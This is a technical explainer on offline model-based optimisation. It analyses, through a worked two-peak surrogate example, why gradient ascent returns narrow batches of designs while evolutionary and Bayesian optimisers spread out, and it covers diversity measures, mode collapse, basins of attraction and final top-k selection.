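# Why gradient-based optimisers concentrate on narrow regions while evolution strategies and Bayesian optimisation spread out

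## The setting: searching a learned model for high scores

Offline model-based optimisation is a way to find new designs, such as DNA sequences, materials or robot bodies, when testing designs during the search is too expensive. Researchers train a model on already-tested designs, search the model for designs with high predicted scores, and test only a small final batch. The search needs an optimiser, an algorithm that decides which designs to try next. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names gradient ascent, evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimisation as the common choices.

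Some of these optimisers return much more varied batches than others, even when they search the same model. The usual explanation is that gradient methods search locally and end up in a small region, while gradient-free methods range more widely. *Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) explains its results this way. Its measurements support the explanation for Bayesian optimisation, but for only one of the two evolutionary algorithms tested.

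### A design task

One standard test problem is TF Bind 8, from the benchmark collection *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022). The goal is to find the eight-letter DNA sequence that binds most strongly to a particular transcription factor, a protein that attaches to DNA. Each position holds one of four letters, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible designs. Biologists have measured the binding strength of all of them, and these measurements serve as the oracle, the true objective that the search is meant to maximise. In a real project the oracle would be a laboratory experiment.

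The dataset contains 32,898 of these sequences with their scores. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), points out that the dataset covers only the bottom half of the scores, so a successful search has to find something better than every example it started from. For the surrogate, the model that learns to predict the score from the sequence, Yao and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units to minimise the squared error on the dataset. Letters do not vary smoothly, so they also trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that turns a sequence into a list of 256 numbers and back. The optimiser searches the space of these numbers, with each coordinate between −4 and 4, and the second network, the decoder, turns the chosen points back into DNA.

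Other tasks in the collection need no such translation. In Superconductor, a design is a list of 86 numbers for the amounts of chemical elements in a material, and the score is the temperature below which the material superconducts. In D'Kitty, a design is a list of 56 numbers for the size, orientation and position of a four-legged robot's limbs, and a physics simulation supplies the score. Nobody can synthesise every candidate superconductor, so the oracle for that task is itself a learned model, a random forest, and its scores are estimates rather than measurements. The estimates are good, since its ranking of materials held out from training had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ranking.

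A model trained on mediocre designs can lead to excellent ones. Trabucco and colleagues illustrate this with the function −x² − y², which is highest at (0, 0). A dataset may contain one design with a good x and another with a good y, but none with both. If the model has learned the additive structure, a search can use it to combine the two. But the search has to move outside the data to do so, and far from the data the model may be badly wrong.

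### Online and offline search

In online search, the optimiser can query the oracle for the score of each design it proposes, so one experiment can correct an overly optimistic prediction about an unknown region. In offline search, there are no oracle queries until someone has chosen the final candidates, so such a prediction stays uncorrected during the search. Kim and colleagues describe offline search as active learning with zero rounds. They recommend that online methods explore uncertain regions to learn about them, but that offline methods mostly avoid those regions.

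Bayesian optimisation fits this setting awkwardly because researchers developed it for online use. Offline, it queries the surrogate instead of the oracle. Each query takes little compute, so the optimiser can make thousands of them, and the search proceeds as it would online. Yao and colleagues ran all their optimisers this way. In their set-up, Bayesian optimisation fits a second model to the surrogate's scores. The second model's uncertainty measures how unsure it is of what the surrogate would predict for an untried design, not how far the surrogate is from the oracle.

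Good average accuracy is not enough for a surrogate, because the few values it gets wrong can be the ones that matter for the search. Qian and colleagues review a proof by Balkanski and others about maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. With access to the true values, a simple greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. The function is also learnable, meaning that a model can predict most of its values closely from a reasonable number of examples. Yet no algorithm that sees only such examples can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum.

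Qian and colleagues propose a different requirement, which they call algorithm-dependent learnability, where the surrogate must be accurate at the designs the optimiser visits during its search. They prove that this is sufficient for greedy and local search on certain discrete problems, and that a version for gradients is sufficient for gradient descent on convex functions. Their theorems do not cover the rugged neural-network surrogates used in practice, but the idea still applies because two optimisers that take different paths through the same surrogate encounter different errors.

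### The three families of optimiser

First-order methods move a design along the gradient, the direction in which the surrogate's score rises fastest. Plain gradient ascent keeps only the current design, while Adam, a popular variant, also keeps running averages of recent gradients, which smooth and rescale its steps. Both need a surrogate with a usable gradient, so they work with a neural network but not a random forest. Each new design is a short step from the last. Researchers usually start from many places at once, but these designs climb independently, so two can end up at the same spot.

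Evolutionary algorithms need only scores. They make a batch of candidates, keep or favour the better ones, and randomly change those to produce the next batch. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) describes evolution strategies as evolutionary algorithms that rely more on random perturbation and selection than on crossing two parents. An evolution strategy stores a mean and a step size, which is the standard deviation of its samples around that mean. After each batch, it shifts the mean towards the samples that scored well. The best-known version, CMA-ES, also stores a covariance matrix, so it can sample further in some directions than in others. CoSyNE, the other evolutionary algorithm in the comparison by Yao and colleagues, stores a population of actual candidates instead of a distribution.

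Bayesian optimisation keeps every design it has tried, together with its score. It fits a probabilistic model, typically a Gaussian process, to this data to predict a score and an uncertainty for each untried design. An acquisition function combines the two numbers to rank the untried designs, and the method tries the highest-ranked one next. Finding that design is itself a small optimisation problem. García Fernández and colleagues note that the method often needs few evaluations but scales badly to many dimensions, which is a concern in a space of 256 coordinates, though newer versions reduce the problem.

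*Learning While Searching* (2026) presents an engineering design method that follows surrogate gradients and checks its designs in a simulator. In one test problem, the parts of a design multiply each other's effects, and a part tuned to the wrong frequency can reach the right one only by a large jump across worse designs, which gradient steps do not make. The method therefore spends some of its simulator calls (1,133 of 2,400 in one configuration) on copies of the best design so far, each with one randomly chosen parameter redrawn. *Learning While Searching* classes this as mutation rather than acquisition because the method does not use a model of usefulness to choose where to jump.

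### The two-peak example

A one-dimensional surrogate is enough to follow each optimiser by hand. Designs are numbers x from −4 to 4, and the surrogate is

f(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/0.08) + 0.7·exp(−(x + 2)²/2).

The first term is a narrow bell-shaped peak at x = 2, with height 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The second is a broad bell-shaped peak at x = −2, with height 0.7 and standard deviation 1. At half their heights, the narrow peak is 0.47 wide and the broad peak is 2.35 wide, on an interval of length 8. The surrogate drops below 0.01 between the peaks.

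The oracle has only the second term, 0.7·exp(−(x + 2)²/2), so the narrow peak is an error in the surrogate. At x = 2 the surrogate predicts a score of 1, but the true score is about 0.0002. The best real design is at x = −2.

### Two meanings of "spread"

A mode is a separate region of high score with lower scores around it. The surrogate above has two modes and the oracle has one. "Spread out" can mean that an optimiser's designs form a wide cloud, possibly all on one mode, or that they cover several modes. A hundred slightly different designs around x = −2 are spread out only in the first sense, while two tight clumps at −2 and 2 are spread out mainly in the second.

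In *Mapping the Fitness Landscape*, Xiang and Yan (2026) use "pseudo-multimodality" to describe a population that looks diverse but whose many distinct members sit in only a few basins. A basin is the area from which a local climb leads to the same peak. They say the goal should be a set of designs that each score within some tolerance of the best and are at least some minimum distance from one another. Which designs qualify depends heavily on both thresholds. In the two-peak example, the true peak is 0.3 lower than the false one, so a tolerance below 0.3 excludes it. With a tolerance of 0.4 and a minimum distance of 0.5, designs at −2.25 and −1.75 both qualify, though they share a mode.

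When the location of every peak is known, counting the peaks that the search found avoids this. *Accurate Peak Detection in Multimodal Optimization via Approximated Landscape Learning* (2025) gives the two standard measures. The peak ratio is the share of all the best peaks that the search located with sufficient accuracy, and the success rate is the share of runs that located every one of them. The peaks are known for artificial test functions but not for realistic tasks such as superconductor design, where researchers use measures that need only the designs themselves.

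### Measures of quality and variety

All the measures below apply to the final selection, which is the k designs with the highest surrogate scores among all the designs the search visited. Yao and colleagues use k = 128.

Two of them measure quality, and both use the oracle. Best@k is the highest oracle score among the k designs, and Median@k is the middle one. Yao and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 and 1 are the worst and best values in the full dataset, though the optimiser may have seen only part of it. They consider Best@k more important because the aim is to find one excellent design. That is reasonable if the laboratory can test all 128. This preference also suits their own method for raising diversity, which does less well on the median. A laboratory with money for only five tests would care more about the typical design.

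The other three describe variety:

- Pairwise diversity is the average distance between two different members of the set. For DNA and other discrete designs the distance is the normalised edit distance, which counts the single-letter changes that turn one sequence into the other. For continuous designs it is the ordinary straight-line distance.
- Minimum novelty looks at each design's distance to the nearest design in the dataset and averages these distances over the set.
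- L1 coverage takes the difference between the largest and smallest value along each dimension and averages it over the dimensions. Kim and colleagues note that it requires continuous coordinates, so a DNA sequence first has to become a list of numbers.

High novelty can be good or bad in offline search. If the dataset behind the two-peak surrogate had no design above x = 0, a candidate at the false peak would have a novelty of at least 2, much higher than most candidates on the true peak.

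Pairwise diversity, the most common of these measures, does not count modes. Suppose a line has three modes, at 0, 2 and 4, and compare two sets of four designs. The first set, 0, 0, 0, 4, has three pairs at distance 0 and three at distance 4, so the average distance is 2. The second set, 0, 2, 2, 4, has one pair at distance 0, four at distance 2 and one at distance 4, so the average is also 2, even though this set covers all three modes and the first covers only two. L1 coverage is also the same for both sets, since both run from 0 to 4.

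The measure can even be higher for the poorer set. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, placed 16 points in a unit square. With four points stacked in each corner, the average distance is 0.91, the highest value possible. With the points spread evenly over the square, it is only 0.71. Maximising the average pushes everything to the edge and leaves the middle empty. *Persona Generators* (2026) warns of the same large holes, and adds that a few extreme outliers can satisfy measures of overall extent. L1 coverage has this weakness because a single design at the far end of the range counts for as much as fifty.

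The two-peak example shows how width and number of modes trade off. One batch has 128 designs spaced evenly from −3.5 to −0.5, all on the broad peak. A second batch has 109 designs at −2 and 19 at 2.

| | Even batch on one peak | Two clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise diversity | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| L1 coverage | 3 | 4 |
| Surrogate modes covered | 1 | 2 |
| Oracle modes covered | 1 | 1 |
| Best@128 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
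| Median@128 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Both batches have the same pairwise diversity. Covering more modes improves a batch only if those modes exist in the oracle. The second batch covers an extra mode of the surrogate that does not exist in the oracle, so testing the 19 designs in that mode would waste experiments.

Researchers who study diversity in other fields have long split it into parts. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, use variety (the number of groups), balance (how evenly the members fall into them) and disparity (how far apart the groups are). In these terms, the number of modes is variety, and pairwise diversity mixes all three. They built collections of 10,000 points in which only one part changed at a time, and checked whether each of 21 measures rose when it should. Average pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives on all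 three parts. Their subject is text, but half of the benchmark consists of artificial points in clusters, much like designs gathered around several peaks.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Space Has Been Explored?*, proposed #Circles, a measure for sets of molecules that comes closer to counting modes. It is the size of the largest subset whose members are all more than a distance t apart. With t = 1 it correctly gives 2 for the set 0, 0, 0, 4 and 3 for the set 0, 2, 2, 4. However, the result depends on t, and Mironov and Prokhorenkova add that the exact value is impractical to compute for large sets. On the two batches in the table, t = 1 gives 3 for the even batch, because the broad peak has room for three designs more than 1 apart, and 2 for the two clumps. The count matches the number of surrogate modes only when t is between 3 and 4, and choosing such a t requires knowing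 how wide the modes are.

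## Why maximising a score does not preserve variety

Maximising a score does not reward an optimiser for finding high scores in several places. In the two-peak example, the batch of 128 designs with the highest average predicted score is 128 copies of x = 2. Replacing one copy with the best design on the true peak would raise the best oracle score in the batch from 0.0002 to 0.7, but it would lower the average predicted score by 0.3/128, or about 0.002. The average does not reward variety because each design contributes only its own predicted score, regardless of what else is in the batch.

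### A lemma about the best possible distribution

Yao and colleagues prove the general result as their Lemma 3.1. Think of the designs that a search proposes as draws from a probability distribution q over the design space. The search should choose q to maximise the expected score,

J(q) = ∫ q(x) f(x) dx.

Suppose that f reaches its highest value, f\*, at a finite number of designs x₁\*, x₂\*, and so on. Any distribution then splits into two parts:

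q(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ δ(x − xⱼ\*) + q̃(x).

Here δ is a Dirac delta, which puts all its probability at a single point, so wⱼ is the probability of proposing exactly xⱼ\*. The remainder, q̃, covers every other design. The lemma shows that if q maximises J, then ∫ q̃(x) dx = 0, which means that a distribution that maximises the expected score has all its probability on the global maximisers. The published lemma is stated for "any distribution", but the proof only works for one that maximises J. The result holds whether f is the oracle or the surrogate.

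The proof shows that q is not optimal if q̃ has positive probability. Every design that q̃ covers scores less than f\*, but the shortfall can be arbitrarily small near a maximiser, so we group the designs by shortfall: more than 1, between 1/2 and 1, between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on. Each design belongs to exactly one group, so at least one group has a positive probability p. If the designs in that group fall short by more than 1/n, the expected score is below f\* − p/n. A spike on any maximiser has a higher expected score, f\*.

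The two-peak surrogate has one global maximiser, at x = 2, so the distribution with the highest expected score puts all its probability there. Moving a share ε of that probability to the top of the true peak lowers the expected score by 0.3ε.

### What the lemma leaves open

If several designs tie for the best score, the lemma does not determine how q divides its probability among them, because an even split has the same expected score as putting all the probability on one design.

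Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make the stronger claim that training a generative model on expected reward leads to collapse even among outcomes with equal rewards. They analyse a model that picks one outcome from a list, using preferences that gradient ascent adjusts. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward). For example, if three outcomes have rewards 1, 1 and 0 and probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average reward is 0.8, so the first two each have an advantage of 0.2. The log ratio of the first to the second therefore grows at the rate 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the more common outcome becomes even more likely relative to the other, although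 their rewards are equal.

This result applies to one learning rule, not to the set of optimal distributions. It also doesn't show that collapse is unavoidable, because if all the outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the ratio never changes. Sinha and colleagues did observe the effect in practice, on a grid with four equally good regions. Two existing training methods put most of their probability on one region, while the correction they propose, which divides each reward by how often the outcome occurs, covered all four.

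The lemma applies to every optimiser that fully succeeds in its search, so it cannot explain why one optimiser returns more varied designs than another. The differences come from where each optimiser stops, what information it keeps from earlier steps and what bonus it adds to the score. Gradient ascent can stop at x = −2, where the slope is zero, even though a higher peak exists. Bayesian optimisation takes account of where it has already searched, and its acquisition function usually adds a bonus for uncertainty, so at each step it maximises something other than the predicted score.

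Some variety therefore arises because runs fail to find the highest score. For example, 64 gradient runs end on both peaks only if some of them miss the higher one.

### Sampling instead of maximising

A search can also aim to draw designs at random, with better designs more likely. Yao and colleagues define such a distribution as

p_τ(x) = exp(τ f(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At τ = 0 every design is equally likely. As τ grows, the distribution concentrates on the global maximisers, as in the lemma. In between, a lower peak keeps a share of the probability that depends on its width as well as its height.

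The Laplace approximation, which replaces the top of each peak with a parabola, gives the shares in the two-peak example. Near a peak of height h, the surrogate is roughly h − c(x − x\*)²/2, where c is the curvature. The integral of exp(τf) over the peak is then about

exp(τh) · √(2π/(τc)).

A bell-shaped peak with height h and standard deviation s has curvature h/s². This is 1/0.04 = 25 for the narrow peak and 0.7/1 = 0.7 for the broad one. Dividing the narrow peak's integral by the broad peak's gives

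exp(τ − 0.7τ) · √(0.7/25) ≈ 0.167 · exp(0.3τ).

The broad peak starts with a sixfold advantage because it is wider, but the narrow peak's advantage from its extra height grows exponentially with τ. The two peaks are equal when exp(0.3τ) = 1/0.167 ≈ 5.98, so τ = 1.79/0.3 ≈ 6. At τ = 20, the narrow peak outweighs the broad one by a factor of 0.167 × exp(6) ≈ 0.167 × 403 ≈ 67. Numerical integration agrees closely at both values of τ.

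| τ | Mass on the narrow peak relative to the broad one | Expected draws on the true (broad) peak, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 64 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 29 |
| 20 | 67 | 2 |
| 40 | 27,000 | 0 |

Width matters more in higher dimensions. If both peaks keep their shape in every direction, the factor of 0.167 applies once per dimension, so in ten dimensions the peaks have equal mass only near τ = 60. Sampling also lowers the average score, because most draws miss the exact top of a peak. In one dimension, the average shortfall is about 1/(2τ), or about 0.08 at τ = 6.

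Sampling from p_τ is equivalent to maximising a different objective, the expected score plus a bonus for entropy. The entropy H(q) is larger the more evenly q spreads its probability. Rearranging the definitions gives

E_q[f] + H(q)/τ = (log Z − KL(q‖p_τ))/τ,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the best q is exactly p_τ. The bonus also settles ties, since equally good designs become equally likely. This contradicts the claim by Sinha and colleagues that collapse happens regardless of entropy bonuses, although in their grid test both existing methods collapsed despite having one.

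A weak bonus makes almost no difference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such a bonus gives every option a non-zero probability, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. But that probability can be too small to matter. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate the odds for a commonly used setting, which corresponds to τ = 1,000. If one option's reward is just 0.1 higher than another's, it becomes exp(100) times more likely, which is more than 10⁴³, so no realistic batch would include the lower-reward option.

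GX-Chen and colleagues also tested when the preferred mode switches from one to another. Their bonus rewards staying close to a reference distribution rather than spreading evenly, so a mode's probability under the reference matters in the same way as width does above. One mode had a reward of 0.75, and the other, which was rarer under the reference, had a reward of 1. The formula predicted a switch at 1/τ ≈ 0.132, and in the experiment the preferred mode changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

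In their method for raising diversity, Yao and colleagues use p_τ, estimated from the dataset, as a target that the distribution of the search's designs should match. They varied τ from 0.01 to 100 on TF Bind 8, with Bayesian optimisation as the optimiser. The best oracle score rose modestly up to about τ = 1, then fell. At large τ the target consists of a few spikes, so matching it no longer encourages variety.

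*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which sample in proportion to the score itself instead of its exponential. They build a design piece by piece and learn how much probability should flow through each partial design. *GFlowState* (2026) summarises the main theorem, which is that the network produces finished designs in proportion to their reward if the flow into every state equals the flow out of it. In the two-peak example, each peak's share of the draws would then be proportional to the area under it, and the true peak would get about 77%. But these shares depend on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every score would make the GFlowNet's draws much more uniform but would leave p_τ unchanged.

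### How final selection removes variety

A search that has found several peaks can lose some of them when it keeps only the k designs with the highest predicted scores. Suppose that 22 of 64 gradient runs end at the false peak and 42 at the true one. These endpoints are 1.83 apart on average. If the laboratory can test 20 designs, all 20 will come from the false peak, because the predicted score is 1 there and 0.7 at the true peak. The average distance between the selected designs is then 0, and the best oracle score is 0.0002. If the laboratory could test 23 designs, the last would come from the true peak and the best oracle score would be 0.7.

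Only the ranking of the peaks matters here, so a gap of 0.001 between them would have had the same effect as the gap of 0.3. Sampling from p_τ would give very different results for the two gaps.

The same problem occurs in active learning, where researchers choose which examples to label next. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) argues that taking the top k assumes the ranking stays the same as results come in. In the example above, the ranking would change as soon as the first test at x = 2 returned 0.0002, and nobody would run 19 more tests there. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) instead draws the batch at random, with probabilities proportional to each score raised to a power α. Setting α = 0 ignores the scores, and a very large α is almost the same as taking the top k.

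*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) reports a result that may reflect this loss of variety. On a molecule design task, improved training found 867 modes, compared with 140 for the standard version. Yet average dissimilarity among the 100 molecules with the highest rewards was only slightly higher, at 0.55 compared with 0.517. Selecting the top 100 may have discarded most of the extra modes, or they may have survived without raising the average much, since an average distance does not count modes.

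Selection can narrow the batch further because it draws from every design a run visited. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, each optimiser proposes designs in batches of 64. It restarts after ten consecutive batches fail to match the best predicted score so far, and stops after three restarts. Selection pools the designs from all the restarts.

Gradient ascent produces many near-duplicates under such a rule. On the two-peak surrogate, any design within 0.169 of x = 2 scores above 0.7 and so beats every design on the true peak. If each step is 0.01 times the gradient, a run that enters this zone is less than 0.001 from the peak after 20 steps. Its later designs differ only in distant decimal places, so removing exact duplicates would not eliminate them. Each scores slightly higher than the last, so the run does not restart while its score is still rising. With 22 runs at the false peak,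 six such steps produce 132 designs, enough to fill the final set.

The measured diversity of a gradient method therefore depends partly on how far back along its path the selection reaches. Yao and colleagues varied k from 16 to 1,024 on TF Bind 8. Pairwise diversity rose with k for gradient ascent and Adam combined with their method. They attribute this to the selection including more of the path between the start and end of the search. Pairwise diversity eventually fell as k grew for evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimisation.

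Selection also limits the benefit of exploration. Bayesian optimisation may try a design because its score is uncertain, but that uncertainty does not raise the design's final rank.

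## How gradient ascent narrows the search

Gradient ascent repeatedly moves a design a short way uphill on the surrogate. The update is

x ← x + η∇f(x),

where the gradient ∇f(x) lists the slope along each dimension and η, the learning rate, scales the step. The slope at x is the only information the step uses. The score at x plays no part, and neither does the height of any other peak or anything that parallel runs have found. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes the method as inherently local, and prone to stopping at local optima or at designs that the surrogate overrates.

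### Basins of attraction

If the steps are small, the starting point alone determines which peak a run climbs. In the two-peak example, the surrogate's lowest point between the peaks is at x ≈ 1.23. Runs that start left of this point climb to the true peak at −2, and the rest climb to the false peak at 2. The false peak's basin is therefore 2.77 wide, or 35% of the interval from −4 to 4. With 64 evenly spread starts, about 22 runs end at the false peak and 42 at the true one.

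The false peak attracts 35% of starts, a large share for a peak whose width at half height is only 6% of the interval. Gradient ascent climbs it from every start between the dip and the right-hand edge because there is no other peak there. The peak's height has little effect on its share. Making it ten times as high would move the dip only from 1.23 to 1.13 and raise the share from 35% to 36%.

*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Batch Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Sharrock, 2026) applies gradient ascent to a similar one-dimensional problem, finding the most informative setting for an experiment. The experiment's sensitivity has four evenly spaced bumps, with heights of 0.4, 0.8, 1.4 and 0.9 above a baseline. The runs start at uniformly spread points, and each climbs to the top of the basin it starts in. Most start outside the tallest bump's basin, so they end at a less informative setting.

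Basins describe where runs end if they continue for long enough. Trabucco and colleagues used 200 steps. With η = 0.01, 200 steps on the two-peak surrogate give very uneven progress:

| Start | Slope at the start | Position after 200 steps | Peak at the end of the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.42 | −1.68 | true |
| 0 | −0.19 | −0.52 | true |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 2.00 | false |
| 3 | −0.0001 | 3.00 | false |

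The surrogate is almost flat around x = 3, so the run that starts there would need more than 40,000 steps to reach the false peak. After 200 steps, only about 11 of the 64 runs are at the false peak. Another ten or so are still stuck to the right of 2.7, and most of the others are spread over the broad peak. The 20 best endpoints would then include about nine designs near −2. If all the runs had finished, the 20 best would be copies of x = 2. Stopping early can therefore produce some of the variety in a gradient method's results. Trabucco and colleagues found that gradient ascent's performance was sensitive to the number of steps.

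A larger learning rate η speeds up the slow runs but can make a narrow peak unstable. Near a peak with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance to the top by 1 − ηc, so the run settles only if η is below 2/c. The limit is 0.08 for the false peak and about 2.9 for the true one. With η = 0.5, a run that starts at 1.99 overshoots to 2.11, then jumps to 0.90 and climbs the true peak. A run that starts at 2.01 jumps the other way, to 3.10, and stalls on the flat part. Large steps can take a run out of its basin, but where it lands depends largely on small differences in its starting point.

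The scale of the inputs also matters, since one learning rate has to suit every dimension. Trabucco and colleagues rescaled each dimension of the continuous designs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the number of dimensions. When they did not rescale the designs and scores, gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse at optimising the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a simulated hopping robot.

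### Momentum and Adam

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. With small steps, the run behaves like a ball rolling with friction over the surrogate turned upside down. A ball that starts at rest cannot cross a ridge higher than its starting point, so the run cannot cross a dip that falls below its starting score. Every start on the true peak's side scores more than 0.0044, the score at the bottom of the dip, so none of these runs can reach the false peak. Some starts on the far right score less than 0.0044, so those runs could in principle pass over the false peak and reach the true one, but only with almost no friction.

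Adam keeps two running averages for each dimension. With g for the current slope, the update at step t is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,
x ← x + η m̂/(√v̂ + ε),

where m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for the averages starting at zero. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. On the first step m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, so the design moves by almost exactly η in each dimension, however small the slope is, unless it is close to ε.

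This makes a big difference in flat regions. From x = 3, Adam with η = 0.01 reaches the false peak in about 100 steps. All 22 runs in the false peak's basin reach it within 200 steps, and the 20 best endpoints are again copies of one design. Adam returns the less varied batch here because it is better at reaching the peak.

In one dimension, Adam's first step goes in the same direction as plain gradient ascent's, but in several dimensions the directions can differ. Suppose the slopes along two dimensions are 100 and 0.01. Plain gradient ascent moves almost entirely along the first dimension, while Adam's first step moves equally far along both. The two runs may end in different basins, so switching to Adam changes the boundaries between basins. With either method, the run collects no information about regions away from its path.

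### Starting from the best known designs

Runs that start close together often end close together. Trabucco and colleagues started theirs from the 128 highest-scoring designs in the dataset, which may all be similar. If the dataset behind the two-peak surrogate had no designs above x = 0, the best ones would all be near −2. Every run would then climb the true peak, so the batch would cover only that mode. Yao and colleagues instead took starting points from a Sobol sequence, which fills the search space more evenly than random draws. On the two-peak surrogate, runs from these points would reach both the true peak and the false one.

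Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues give a bound on how far a surrogate can lead a run astray from a given start, in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (2024). They compare m gradient steps on the surrogate f with m steps on the oracle g from the same design. The oracle scores at the two endpoints differ by at most

mηℓ(1 + ημ)^(m−1) · max|∇g − ∇f|,

where ℓ is the steepest slope of the oracle and μ limits how quickly that slope changes. In the two-peak example ℓ = 0.42, μ = 0.7 and the largest difference between the slopes is 3.03. With η = 0.01, the bound is 0.14 after 10 steps. After 200 steps it is about 10, which says nothing, since the oracle's scores only range from 0 to 0.7. Hoang and colleagues point out the trade-off: a search that barely moves stays close to what the oracle's own gradient would give, but it also stays far from the best design.

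Good starting designs are not always available. *ROMO* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2023) studies problems where some dimensions are fixed, such as the temperature of the air entering a boiler. Most known designs that meet such a constraint are mediocre, so a run has to pass through unfamiliar designs to reach a good one. Many surrogates make deliberately pessimistic predictions for unfamiliar designs so that the search does not exploit overestimates. *ROMO* argues that too much pessimism traps these runs in local optima. The runs could then produce a varied batch simply because they cannot get far from their different starting points.

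### Shared slopes and the edges of the search space

Runs can also converge from starts that are far apart. Suppose the surrogate is a tilted plane, f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, with no zero slopes. Every run takes the same steps, so the distances between runs do not change until one reaches the edge of the search space in some dimension. That run stops moving in that dimension, where the other runs catch up. All runs end in the same corner, so their pairwise diversity is zero.

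Away from the training data, a neural surrogate can also lead gradient ascent to the edge of the search space. Yao and colleagues used a piecewise linear network, whose predictions become exactly linear far enough along any straight line. If the predicted score rises along that line, there is no peak to stop the run before it reaches the edge. They measured a pairwise diversity of 0.0 for gradient ascent on both Superconductor and D'Kitty. Runs that ended in the same corner of the search space would explain this result, but so would a final selection full of near-duplicates from the end of a single run.

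The objective itself can also lead separate runs to the same region, as it does in *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), a robot design method. The method trains a neural network to predict how well a shared controller would walk with a given robot body. It then freezes the network and uses Adam to improve the body, limiting the size of each update and keeping every body parameter between −1 and 1.

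Bohlinger and Peters reduced the predicted return by 100 times the mean squared distance from a reference body. This penalty pulls every run towards the same point, which reduces variety but keeps the search where the predictions are reliable. They added it because, in preliminary experiments, runs without it often reached bodies with high predicted returns whose real performance collapsed.

### What more starts can and cannot fix

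If a basin fills a share p of the search space, each random start has a probability p of landing in it. The probability that n independent starts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Basin's share of the space | Chance that 64 starts all miss it | Starts needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | below 10⁻¹¹ | 7 |
| 5% | 4% | 59 |
| 1% | 53% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

A basin can cover most of the range in every dimension and still fill a tiny share of a high-dimensional space. If a basin covers 90% of the range in each of D'Kitty's 56 dimensions, it fills 0.9⁵⁶, or 0.3%, of the space, and 64 random starts all miss it 84% of the time. In the 256-dimensional latent space for DNA, the same coverage gives a share of about 2 in a trillion. Real basins need not be box-shaped, and a single basin may fill most of the space, but 64 starts sample either space very sparsely.

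*Supercharging Simulation-Based Inference for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) notes that modern hardware can evaluate many designs in parallel, often in the time it takes to evaluate one. Its method runs gradient ascent from many random starts at once and penalises crowding, since the designs may otherwise cluster during the ascent.

More starts find more basins, but they find false peaks as readily as true ones. On the two-peak surrogate, using ten times as many starts would make the final batch less varied. With 64 starts, about 22 would end at the false peak and 42 at the true one, so a batch of 128 chosen only from the endpoints would have room for both groups. With 640 starts, about 221 would end at the false peak, enough to fill the batch if it were chosen by predicted score.

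### Adding noise to the steps

Random noise allows a run to leave its basin. Sharrock compared gradient ascent with Langevin updates, which add a random displacement to each gradient step. In its simplest form, the update is

x ← x + η∇f(x) + √(2η/τ) z,

where z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. If η is small and the run is long enough, the designs it visits follow approximately p_τ, the distribution that makes better designs more likely. A lower τ means more noise. In the long run the starting point no longer matters, and neither does the size of a peak's basin.

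However, noise can take many steps to move a run from one peak to the other. At τ = 6 the two peaks have equal probability, but a run at the false peak with η = 0.01 needs roughly 70,000 steps on average to cross. The number of steps grows roughly exponentially with τ times the depth of the dip. In a search of a few hundred steps, the noise would mostly spread designs around the peak that each run was already climbing, which would raise pairwise diversity without adding modes.

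Estimating the gradient can also introduce noise. Bohlinger and Peters averaged their network's predictions over a different random batch of robot states at each step, which made the search path less regular. They did not choose the size of this noise to move runs between peaks.

A search can make occasional large jumps instead of adding constant noise. The engineering method in *Learning While Searching* jumps by randomly redrawing one parameter of its best design, and does so less often as the search goes on. In one configuration, every second simulator call was a jump for the first 2,000 calls, and every third after that.

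### Searching the latent space of a generative model

For DNA and other discrete designs, gradient ascent usually works in the latent space of a generative model, where each point is a list of numbers that the model's decoder turns into a design. TF Bind 8 has only 65,536 possible sequences, so whole regions of its 256-dimensional latent space decode to the same sequence. Runs that end far apart in latent space may therefore produce identical DNA.

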